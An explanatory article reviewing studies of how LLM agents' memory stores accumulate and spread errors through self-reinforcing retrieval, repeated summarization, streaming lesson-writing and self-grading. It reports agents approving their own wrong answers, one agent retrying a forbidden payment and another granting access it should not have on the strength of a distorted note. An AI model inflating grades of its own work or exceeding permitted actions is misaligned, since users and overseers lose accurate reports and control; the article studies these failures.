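| 21 | 4 of 8 | true | 32.3% | 8 of 8 | false | 96.8% |
| 150 | 2 of 8 | true | 6.9% | 8 of 8 | false | 99.4% |

Both runs began with the same balance of evidence, but Gemma's first answer differed between them, and each store then moved further toward its run's first answer. Gemma gave the true figure 148 times out of 150 in the first run and never in the second.

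The two runs were about different companies with different figures, so their outcomes need not have differed by chance. Across the 220 runs, the random seed, which chooses the company and its figures, accounted for 57.9% of the variation in the final share, while the model accounted for only 6.0%. Something about the particular case seems to push models toward one outcome or the other.

### Larger models and real facts

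Chen and colleagues expected larger commercial models to end up captured less than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Newer models are much stronger than these two, but it isn't obvious that they should do better, because believing the majority is reasonable when nine entries out of ten give the same figure and there is no other source.

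A model that already knows the answer has a source besides the entries. To test the effect of this knowledge, Chen and colleagues took 36 capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used other real capitals as the false answers. They first asked each question without any entries to measure how often the models knew the answer. When all eight entries were false, the models repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the third of the capitals they knew least well, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. For the invented companies, they had repeated it 100% of the time.

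This difference had a large effect over a whole run. Granite and Ministral ended captured in about 76% of their runs on invented companies, but in only about 17% of 360 runs on real capitals, which also began with nine false entries out of ten. In another experiment, all five models started with nine false entries that gave three different false answers. They ended captured in 87 of 100 runs when the false answers were similar figures for an invented company, and in 7 of 100 when the false answers were real capitals. Knowledge in a model's weights clearly helps protect its record from false entries, but the stock agent's weights contain no information about what was on the shelf this morning.

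The real facts also gave Chen and colleagues a way to test a simple threshold. Suppose that only one of $n$ entries is false. A draw of eight includes it with probability $8/n$, so the chance of a new false entry is $8c(1)/n$. The false share grows if this is more than $1/n$, which means that

$$c(1)>\frac{1}{8}$$

When one of eight entries is false, an agent that repeats it more than one time in eight will therefore tend to spread it, even though the other seven contradict it. This rule matched the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs on real capitals that started with one false entry in ten. But Chen and colleagues measured the copy probability in the same runs, so the result confirms how the loop works and doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome.

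### When the search ranks entries by similarity

Most memory systems retrieve entries by similarity rather than at random, and this changes the results considerably. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on two models with ten companies each, in a store that also held 90 unrelated entries.

| Start of the run | Captured with random draws | Captured with similarity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry in ten | 53% | 3% |
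| Nine false entries in ten | 93% | 100% |

With similarity ranking, the search returned the same eight entries at every step that was checked. The agent kept adding answers to the store but didn't read them back, so the store filled up with whatever answer those eight entries produced. Whether a store starts out mostly right or mostly wrong, this keeps it that way.

The question contains the company's name but not its figure, so true and false entries match it almost equally well and the search can't rank them by accuracy. Two other search methods, which compare words or short strings of letters, returned the eight oldest entries. An agent using such a search might record a correct figure and never retrieve it.

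Chen and colleagues thought ranking reduces capture because it removes variation from the evidence. To test this, they fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random, starting each run with one false entry in ten. The share of runs that ended captured was 45% with no places fixed, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with eight. They had predicted a decline at every step, but captures rose by one run out of 20 between four and six fixed places. The prediction therefore failed, but the experiment was too small to decide the question.

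### What remains unexplained

Several of Chen and colleagues' other explanations failed more clearly. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction the store had moved by the third step predicted the outcome. They first attributed this to the size of the store, since each new answer matters less as the store grows. But they calculated that at any point in the first 49 steps, the remaining answers could still move the store to either extreme, so its size can't explain why the outcome is usually settled by the third step.

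Chen and colleagues also expected a larger starting store to give more uniform results. If the answers were independent apart from the effect of the store's contents, starting with 80 entries instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of a model's results by a factor of 2.83. The spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. Something else links a model's answers within a run, and the researchers don't know what it is.

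The drift equation itself gives a puzzling result. According to it, four of the five models should move towards the truth from a store that is 90% false, but all five usually ended captured. An approximation may be part of the reason. The equation treats the eight entries as independent draws, which gives Gemma an 80% chance of a false first answer. In fact, the software draws eight different entries from a store of ten, so Gemma sees either seven or eight false ones. The chance of a false answer is then

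$$0.8\times0.93+0.2\times1\approx0.94$$

which is above 90%, so the false share should rise on average. The same correction reverses the prediction for Phi-4, but not for Granite or Ministral, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The starting share of false entries made surprisingly little difference to how often Gemma ended captured. It ended captured in 50% of runs that began with one false entry in ten, 70% of those that began with three, 75% with five and 68% with nine. Yet in the main experiment, Gemma repeated a lone false entry only 3% of the time, so capture from one false entry should have been very rare.

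The 3% may be misleading, because the main experiment began with nine false entries. Only runs that moved towards the truth reached draws with one false entry, so the figure covers companies for which Gemma was already more likely to give the true answer. Perhaps the model is more likely to give one of the two numbers for each company, whether or not that number is true. This would explain why the starting share matters so little, why the outcome is settled early and why a larger store doesn't make the results more uniform. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to swap which number counts as true and run the loop again.

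If this is right, the disappearance of an error from the store without outside correction may not be evidence that the model recognised it. Gemma could not have known from its training which figure was correct, because the company was invented.

### Following past experience on new tasks

Real agents reuse old solutions for similar tasks, though they rarely answer the same question 150 times. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined three agents that store each task with their own solution and retrieve similar cases as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans routes for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network.

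All three showed what the researchers call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the old solution was right, but the agent tends to repeat the error when it was wrong. If the agent also saves the new solution, it then has two bad examples for the next task.

The table compares three ways of running the store. The first keeps a fixed set of initial examples, the second adds every solution, and the third adds only solutions that pass a check against the correct answer.

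| Agent | Fixed examples | Every solution added | Only verified solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

When the health-records agent stored every solution, it had more than 2,400 examples instead of 100, but its accuracy fell. The store of verified solutions was less than half that size and worked far better. The agents in the third column had help that a working agent lacks, because somebody already knew the correct answers. But the comparison shows that whether experience-following does harm depends on whether the stored solutions are right.

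Xiong and colleagues also separated the effect of the errors from the effect of having more examples. For the driving agent, they retrieved the same cases but replaced the agent's stored routes with the correct ones. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks. So the errors did more harm over time, even though the agent was working on new tasks.

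### Stores that replace their entries

The ceiling of 159/160 applies only if nothing ever leaves the store. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse the opposite design, in which a fixed number of places hold entries that newer ones can replace. Suppose that at each update a good entry turns bad with a probability of at most $\gamma$, and a bad one turns good with a probability of at least $\lambda$. As with repeated reviews of an answer, losses and repairs balance in the long run, whatever the starting share, so the share $e$ of bad entries obeys

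$$e\le\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda}$$

If 2% of good entries turn bad at each update and 8% of bad ones turn good, at most 20% are bad in the long run.

This seems much more hopeful than an append-only store that can end up 99% false, but the formula assumes a constant repair rate. If an agent writes each replacement after reading its other entries, the repair rate depends on what those entries contain. Suppose all eight places in a store hold the same false figure. Chen and colleagues' models copied the figure every time in that situation, so $\lambda$ would be zero. The store would also have lost the one true entry that an append-only store always keeps.

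RoMeRL corrects its memory using evidence from outside that memory. It keeps up to four past attempts for each task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure, and scores them by whether later tasks succeed. These scores can still be wrong, because all the entries retrieved for a successful task share the credit. A useless entry can therefore score well if it is retrieved with a useful one, a problem Yang and colleagues call the memory-reward trap.

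In a test where 10% of the initial entries were noise, noise made up 0.15% of RoMeRL's store after ten rounds, compared with 1.02% for an earlier system that scores every stored attempt separately. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, which would require repeating tasks with and without each entry. Without those values, the formula can't yet predict how many errors a real store will hold.

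A third design keeps competing conclusions instead of choosing between them. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives each candidate a probability and raises it as supporting observations arrive, using a rule called noisy-OR. If two independent observations would each make a conclusion 50% likely on their own, together they make it

$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.5)=75\%$$

likely. An agent that sees both candidates at least knows that there is a conflict. But if it counts its own repeated answers as new observations, five of them would raise the probability to 97% without any new evidence. Chen and colleagues name this design as the cheapest next experiment for their loop, and they decline to guess how it would turn out.

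### Are real agents closed loops?

One objection is that Chen and colleagues removed everything that normally corrects an agent. A coding agent runs tests, a shopping agent gets error messages, and users complain when an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how often real stores behave like theirs. Their results support part of the objection, because models that knew the capitals ended up captured much less often, and adding a few true entries early in a run also helped.

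An agent can receive feedback and still fail to use it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line, where they can run their solutions and see what happens. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, and when a check signalled an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Yet they detected only 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, so they fixed about three in ten of their wrong solutions.

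An agent can also misinterpret a clear signal from its environment. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. The system rejects the payment, but the agent concludes that it carried out the steps in the wrong order. It then saves advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again.

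In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe how a bad rule can return after somebody deletes it. When the agent follows the rule, the log of its actions goes into the memory store. If the agent later looks for lessons in that log, it may derive the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found that later rules tended to be associated with earlier ones in the way it predicts, though this doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

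In one study, agents received the outcome of every training task, but the benefit of memory varied a great deal between models. On a set of simulated science experiments, Gemma 4 31B solved 44.2% of tasks without memory and 56.3% with a store of past attempts and its own rules. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, fell from 9.4% to 7.2% with the same kind of store. Feedback is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that a record improves.

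The objection is strongest for claims that the agent's work regularly tests. If the stock agent records the wrong password for a supplier's website, it will find out the next time it logs in. If it wrongly records that a customer prefers Tuesday deliveries, the customer may accept whatever day the agent proposes and never mention the mistake. The same agent can therefore work in a closed loop for one entry and an open loop for another. A false count of 41 boxes falls in between, because nothing contradicts it until the agent scans the shelf again or somebody finds the shelf empty.

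## Rewriting the record into summaries and lessons

An agent that runs for months collects far more text than it can read at once, so it condenses old entries into summaries and turns finished tasks into lessons for later ones. Condensing helps even when the full text would fit, because Anthropic warns developers about "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context window fills up. But each rewrite can drop or distort information.

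### Two rewrites of the same notes

Suppose the stock agent condenses Monday's entries that evening, and condenses the resulting summary again at the end of the week.

| | A detail | A condition | A doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's entries | Scanner at nine o'clock: 14 boxes | Owner: order at most ten boxes at a time while the painters are in the storeroom | Supplier: twenty more boxes will probably come next Thursday |
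| First rewrite | About 14 boxes | Orders of at most ten for now | Twenty more expected next Thursday |
| Second rewrite | Enough boxes | The owner wants orders of at most ten | Delivery of twenty next Thursday |

Neither rewrite is careless. "For now" makes sense to anyone who knows about the painters, but the agent wrote the second summary from the first one alone and couldn't know what the phrase referred to. It will keep placing small orders after the painters leave. It also can't tell when the shelf will be empty, and it will rely on a delivery that the supplier never promised.

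Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift" and gives the example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, it has summarized its history at least three times. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The example is hypothetical, but Du writes that deployed assistants have had similar problems.

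Real rewrites show the same pattern. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite its lesson from a single puzzle 50 times. The solution to the puzzle was to recolour the largest object. The first version included "max size". By the fiftieth, the lesson was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying that the attribute was size.

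Models omit facts from memory updates much more often than they invent them. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trained a model to update its memory reliably and had another model judge each update. The judge found a major omission in 8.08% of updates, a distorted fact in 0.14% and an invented one in 0.01%. The other methods in the comparison did worse. Even at the trained model's rate, an agent has a 57% chance of at least one major omission in ten updates, if omissions are independent.

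Rewriting a record can easily remove doubts, because a sentence still reads well without them. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems which extract facts from conversations can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement with a date. In one example, an agent then gave someone access they weren't entitled to. When the note kept the doubt, as in "Alice is *probably* an admin", agents acted on it at most 40% of the time, and some never did. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how an agent can also make a user's preference sound stronger each time it summarises it.

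An agent is also less likely to check a claim when its record no longer shows that the claim was uncertain. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent that tries a web service once, gets an error and writes down that the service failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees the successful response that would contradict its note.

### False claims that survive a rewrite

A rewrite can also preserve a mistake. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study agents that replace their whole memory at every step, using the old memory, the last action and the new observation. They define "self-consistency bias" as the persistence of false claims from the old memory. To look for it, they compare each claim with what the environment reported and label the claim consistent, contradicted, ambiguous or missing.

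In one episode, the agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the location but kept repeating the claim about the pot, although later observations still showed it empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never noted that it had been wrong. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it.

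Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. They also point out that counting surviving errors isn't enough, because an agent that erases its whole memory would get a perfect score. A useful test also has to count how many true claims survive. They trained agents in several ways to manage memory better, and the best method raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but they didn't measure whether those agents inherited fewer false claims.

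### Solving the same puzzles again, with lessons

Zhang and colleagues tested whether lessons can do harm even when an agent derives them from correct solutions. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. The puzzles came in six families. In one family, the rule applies to the largest object, and in another it applies to the objects inside a frame.

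The agent wrote its lessons in one of two ways:

$$S=\phi(e_1,\dots,e_n)\qquad\text{or}\qquad S_k=\phi(S_{k-1},e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the $k$-th puzzle with its correct solution, $S$ is the set of lessons and $\phi$ is the model that writes them. In the one-pass design on the left, the model reads all the puzzles together. In the streaming design on the right, it updates its lessons after every puzzle, so the first puzzle can affect the final lessons only through all the later rewrites. An agent at work is usually in the streaming situation, because its tasks arrive one at a time.

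GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in the main test without any memory. After one-pass consolidation it still solved all or nearly all of them. After ten rounds of streaming it solved 10 of the 19, or about 53%, although it had seen the correct solution to every puzzle in every round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that the model failed, but the results give it as the share that the model still solved.)

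In one such run, the memory held a single lesson after ten rounds, about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. The model then tried a new puzzle, whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but when given the lesson it looked for a frame, erased everything and got none right.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues chose the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them, and it may have solved some by luck. Over ten repeats of the experiment, streaming averaged 55.8%, but one-pass consolidation averaged only 70.0%. They then took 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory in at least half of ten runs. The model averaged 58.5% on these without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. Lucky selection can't explain the fall between the first round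 and the tenth, because both figures come from streaming on the same puzzles. After ten rounds, the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs.

### Rewriting, adding and keeping the originals

Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons, to find out which part of streaming causes the harm. The table shows the model's accuracy after 400 updates on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

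| What the agent kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it could only add to, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original puzzles with their solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures don't clearly support that. Forbidding rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20 points. The bigger problem in this test seems to be that imperfect old lessons influenced the new ones. When the agent updated its lessons after every eight puzzles instead of after each one, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped. Hiding them is also impractical, because an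 agent that can't see its lessons keeps writing the same ones. In the test with eight puzzles at a time, these repeated lessons eventually outgrew the context window.

The originals in the last row included the exact program that solved each puzzle. When the agent kept solutions in ordinary language instead, it scored 70.4%, about the same as the best set of lessons. So part of the originals' advantage may come from the precision of code.

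The researchers also gave four strong models full control of their own memory, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory greatly helped three of the four models at first, but all four models' scores later fell. Measuring the fall from each model's best score somewhat exaggerates it, because the best of many scores usually includes some luck. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, so memory that has got worse can still be better than none. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both finished ten points below their scores without memory.

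Prompt length doesn't explain the losses, because accuracy fell by less than four points when Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (pieces of words). An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, measured after ten rounds of streaming, mainly by telling the model to treat its lessons as hints that might be wrong.

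### Why the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. First, the agent combines experiences that don't belong together. One lesson about frames also included instructions to match shapes inside and outside the frame and to mark their centres. It mixed three families of puzzle and fitted no actual puzzle. When the model could choose what to keep, it did tell the families apart and eventually stored examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles, which is too late for an agent that has to write a lesson at every step.

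Second, lessons lose the conditions under which they apply, and then interfere with other tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, an agent noted that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter or an oven, which is bad advice when the task is to freeze something. The agent worked through 15 kinds of task, either writing separate lessons for each or adding them all to one set. Overgeneralised lessons accumulated about five times as fast in the combined set, and the agent scored much lower with it.

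Third, an agent that sees only similar examples writes lessons that fit those examples too closely. After many rounds on one family of puzzles, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on slight variations.

These causes suggest that agents should wait for more evidence before writing a lesson. Waiting helped in ten repeated runs. After 400 steps, accuracy was 43.2% when the agent had to update its lessons one puzzle at a time and 59.0% when it saw 32 at a time. Letting the agent decide when to consolidate was less reliable. With eight puzzles at a time, it scored 39.8% when it could choose and 47.8% when it had to consolidate.

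### Errors that return after deletion

An agent can draw the wrong lesson even from an accurate log. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 saw its failed attempts as well as its successes, which should have helped it remove bad lessons. Several of the failed programs erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated this bug as a pattern and wrote a lesson about letter-like shapes whose strokes have to move sideways. No such puzzles existed, but two of its five final lessons described them.

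An agent can also relearn a deleted rule from its log. Wang and colleagues describe this as error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the stock agent wrongly concludes that the supplier takes orders only on Mondays, and follows this rule for three months before the owner deletes the rule. The log now contains accurate records of a dozen successful orders, all placed on a Monday, which together suggest the same rule.

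To see whether this happens, Wang and colleagues recorded which rules an agent retrieved for each task and which new rules it later derived from the logs of those tasks. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from logs influenced by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the new one look harmful.

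### Guidance that the agent throws away

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps the full log and outcome of every attempt, but stores no rules. For each new task, it retrieves similar attempts and either reads them directly or uses them to write guidance for that task. The guidance can describe actions that worked, outline a strategy, or warn against earlier mistakes. The agent deletes the guidance when the task is over.

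To choose among these four modes, the agent looks at up to ten similar past tasks and picks the mode $\mu$ with the highest value of

$$U(\mu)=\hat r(\mu)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

$\hat r(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on the most similar and most recent ones. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the agent had to write guidance. $N$ is the number of similar tasks, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the mode. The second term gives a larger bonus to modes the agent has tried less often. With ten similar tasks and $c$ set to 0.5, a mode used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38.

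Wang and colleagues compared this design with agents that store only raw attempts, only rules, or both. They also tested Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes a critique of its attempts. The tasks came from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and WebShop (online shopping). The table shows the percentage of new tasks each agent completed after ten rounds of learning.

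| Model and tasks | Raw attempts | Rules | Both | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | **54.7** |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | **96.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | **54.0** |
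| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | **52.6** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | **98.0** | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | **53.3** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings. In the other two, both with Gemma, Reflexion was slightly ahead on ALFWorld and storing both kinds of memory was ahead on ScienceWorld, but both margins are small compared with the variation between runs. On average, Anti-Persistence completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for raw attempts alone and about 49% for either design that stored rules.

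Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its logs, so this comparison doesn't show that deleting the guidance caused the improvement. A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. Deleting it was better in all four settings, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama and by 3.3 and 6.7 with Qwen. Errors can still return in this design, because the temporary guidance affects the agent's actions and the log records those actions. In the stock example, the log would still contain the dozen Monday orders after the rule about Mondays was gone.

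### Why agents still need lessons

Raw logs aren't enough on their own, because they keep growing and reading more of them doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of past attempts that Anti-Persistence retrieved from five to ten, Qwen's success rate fell from 96.0% to 91.3% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 48.7% on WebShop.

Lessons are also easier to apply in new situations than raw logs. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) studied coding agents that used memories from one kind of programming task on another. In one of its examples, an agent with a raw log copied commands that didn't fit the new task and caused errors, while a general insight led to a working solution. *MemCollab* (2026) adds that a raw log mixes what the task requires with the habits of the model that produced it, which makes the log less useful to a different model. Its method compares a better and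 a worse attempt at the same task and keeps what made the difference.

Even Zhang and colleagues' results partly support using lessons. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, between 57% and 75% with lessons from three published systems, and 91% with raw attempts. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one system's lessons and at most 70% with any selection of raw attempts.

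A correct lesson can help an agent considerably. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 AppWorld tasks, with and without rules they had prepared in advance. It completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. An agent's success therefore depends heavily on who judges whether its lessons are correct. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules before storage raised the success rate of an agent that kept only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule that passes the screening can still do harm.

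The disagreement is mainly about what to do with the evidence after writing a lesson, rather than whether to write one. Anti-Persistence writes lessons constantly but goes back to the logs for each new one. Du, like Zhang and colleagues, recommends keeping the raw records alongside any summaries. Linking each lesson to its sources lets the agent find the originals when a lesson matters, and makes it easier to trace what depends on a bad entry. If the stock agent's limit of ten boxes links to the owner's message, the agent can reread the message before a busy week and see that the limit applied only while the painters were there.

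## Letting an agent grade its own memories

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge although she has never checked it and nobody has told her it works. Whenever she sees the gauge read full, she believes the tank is full. The reading and her belief agree, so she notes that the gauge was right that day. After a month of such notes, she concludes the gauge is reliable.

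When an agent answers a question, grades its own answer and saves the grade, the same model produces both the answer and the grade. Its record can therefore fill with good grades even if the answers are wrong.

### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

Roxanne's argument has five steps:

1. The gauge reads full.
2. The tank is full, because the gauge reads full.
3. So the gauge was right today.
4. The same thing has happened every day for a month.
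5. So the gauge is reliable.

Almost everyone agrees that she can't find out this way whether the gauge works, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. She can see the gauge, step 3 only combines the two steps before it, and step 5 is an ordinary generalisation from a good track record. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that people can know something just because a reliable process produced the belief. If the gauge happens to work, reliabilism allows step 2, and the rest seems to follow. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that lets people learn from a source before they know that it is reliable.

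Roxanne would record a match whether the gauge worked or its needle was stuck, so even thirty matches don't change the odds that the gauge works. Suppose she measured the fuel with a stick instead, and a working gauge would agree with the stick 95% of the time and a broken one 30%. Each match would then roughly triple the odds that the gauge works.

William Alston called arguments of this kind epistemically circular in 1986. Roxanne has to rely on the gauge to accept step 2, although the argument isn't circular in the usual sense, because the gauge's reliability isn't one of its premises. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But someone who trusts a crystal ball can give the same argument, so it doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones. Alston was mainly interested in sense perception, which people can't check without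 using their senses. Roxanne's problem is easier, because she can drive to a petrol station and see how much fuel the tank takes.

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a general rule against such arguments in 2010, called "No Feedback". Suppose someone draws intermediate conclusions from some evidence, and then a final conclusion from those. Roughly, the rule forbids the final conclusion from gaining more support this way than the original evidence gives it directly. Roxanne's evidence is a list of gauge readings, which alone is little evidence about whether the gauge works. She can conclude more only by treating each reading as a fact about the tank and forgetting that it was uncertain. If the gauge has a 90% chance of being right each day, independently of other days, the chance that all thirty of her notes are true is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, even though her log shows thirty successes out of thirty.

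Judging a source by its own reports is partly defensible. A witness who says only "I am honest" gives a court nothing to check, but a dishonest witness who testifies for days will probably contradict themselves. A long, detailed testimony without contradictions is therefore some evidence of honesty. Similarly, Roxanne would have reason to doubt her gauge if it still read full after 500 kilometres without refuelling. Alston later called this kind of support "significant self-support", to distinguish it from the trivial kind available to any source.

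This defence works because readings can fail the test, but many faults will pass it. A gauge that always reads ten litres too high still falls as she drives and rises when she refuels. If the stock agent's scanner counts the same five empty boxes as full every morning, its figures will still match the sales and deliveries.

### How often models approve their own mistakes

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents give good grades to their own wrong answers. Each agent answered factual questions, graded its answers without seeing the correct ones, and stored both. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The models can't be ranked by these figures, because the researchers didn't determine the correct answers the same way for all three. But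 the figures show that the problem isn't limited to one developer's models or to weak ones.

A lenient grader does more harm when the agent is wrong more often. Suppose an agent approves 31% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If it gets 10% of questions wrong, less than 4% of the answers it approves are wrong, but if it gets 90% wrong, about 76% of the answers it approves are wrong. In one set of 300 graded answers in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 144 as right, but only 15 of those were, so about 90% of the answers it approved were wrong. It approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in this set, so the approval rate for wrong answers evidently varies between sets of questions.

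Asadolahi and colleagues prove that lowering all of an overly generous agent's grades doesn't help, because a right answer and a wrong answer with the same grade will still have the same grade afterwards. To separate them, a developer needs information about the individual answers.

### How a good grade gives a wrong entry more influence

An agent's grades for its memories affect what it does next. Asadolahi and colleagues define an entry's influence as the probability that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. An inflated grade can raise both the probability and the trust.

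Retrieval is affected if the search prefers entries with high grades. Suppose it picks entry $i$, with grade $Q_i$, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{Q_i/T}$$

where a smaller $T$ means a stronger preference for high grades. Take a store with 90 right entries and 10 wrong ones, and set $T$ to 0.5. If the right entries have a grade of 1 and the wrong ones have a grade of 0, each right entry is about 7.4 times as likely to come up as each wrong one, and only 1.5% of retrievals return a wrong entry. If the agent gives every entry a grade of 1, that share rises to 10%. The wrong entries have gained nearly seven times as much influence, although their number hasn't changed.

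Many systems retrieve the entries most similar to the task, regardless of their grades. An inflated grade can still do harm if the agent sees it next to the entry. If an agent follows an old solution 20% of the time when its grade is bad and 60% of the time when its grade is good, then grading a wrong solution as good instead of bad triples the chance that the agent will follow it.

Asadolahi and colleagues ran an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. The agent graded its own queries, approving 90% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones. For each question, it read its four most similar earlier attempts and their grades. It got 32% of new questions wrong when none of those four attempts had been wrongly approved, and 61% wrong when all four had been.

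### A model of the feedback

If wrong entries cause new errors and the agent approves some of those errors, the store can get worse over time. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with a short model. Let $p$ be the share of trusted entries that are wrong, where a trusted entry is one that the agent has approved. The error rate on new tasks is

$$e(p)=\min(1,\;e_0+\kappa p)$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate when none of the trusted entries is wrong, and the coupling $\kappa$ measures how strongly wrong entries raise it. The agent approves a wrong answer with probability $\ell$ and a right one with probability $s$, so the share of wrong answers among newly approved entries is

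$$q(p)=\frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell+(1-e(p))\,s}$$

The store settles at a level where $p=q(p)$, because new entries are then wrong as often as the old ones.

Suppose the base error rate is 0.3, the agent approves 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, and the coupling is 0.38. At the start, the agent gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong and approves 12 of those answers. It gets 70 right and approves 63. So 12 of its 75 trusted entries, or 16%, are wrong.

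If the agent never read its entries, the share would stay at 16%. But it does read them, which raises its error rate to 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.16, or about 36%. About 20.1% of the entries it approves in the next round are then wrong, followed by 21.1% and 21.4%. The limit is the solution of

$$0.19p^2-0.598p+0.12=0$$

between 0 and 1, which is about 21.5%. By then the agent gets 38% of its tasks wrong instead of 30%.

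In the same model, lenient grading can also be much better than none. If the agent approved everything, 0.3/(1 − 0.38), or 48%, of its trusted entries would end up wrong. Grading more than halves this share because the agent still approves right answers more often than wrong ones.

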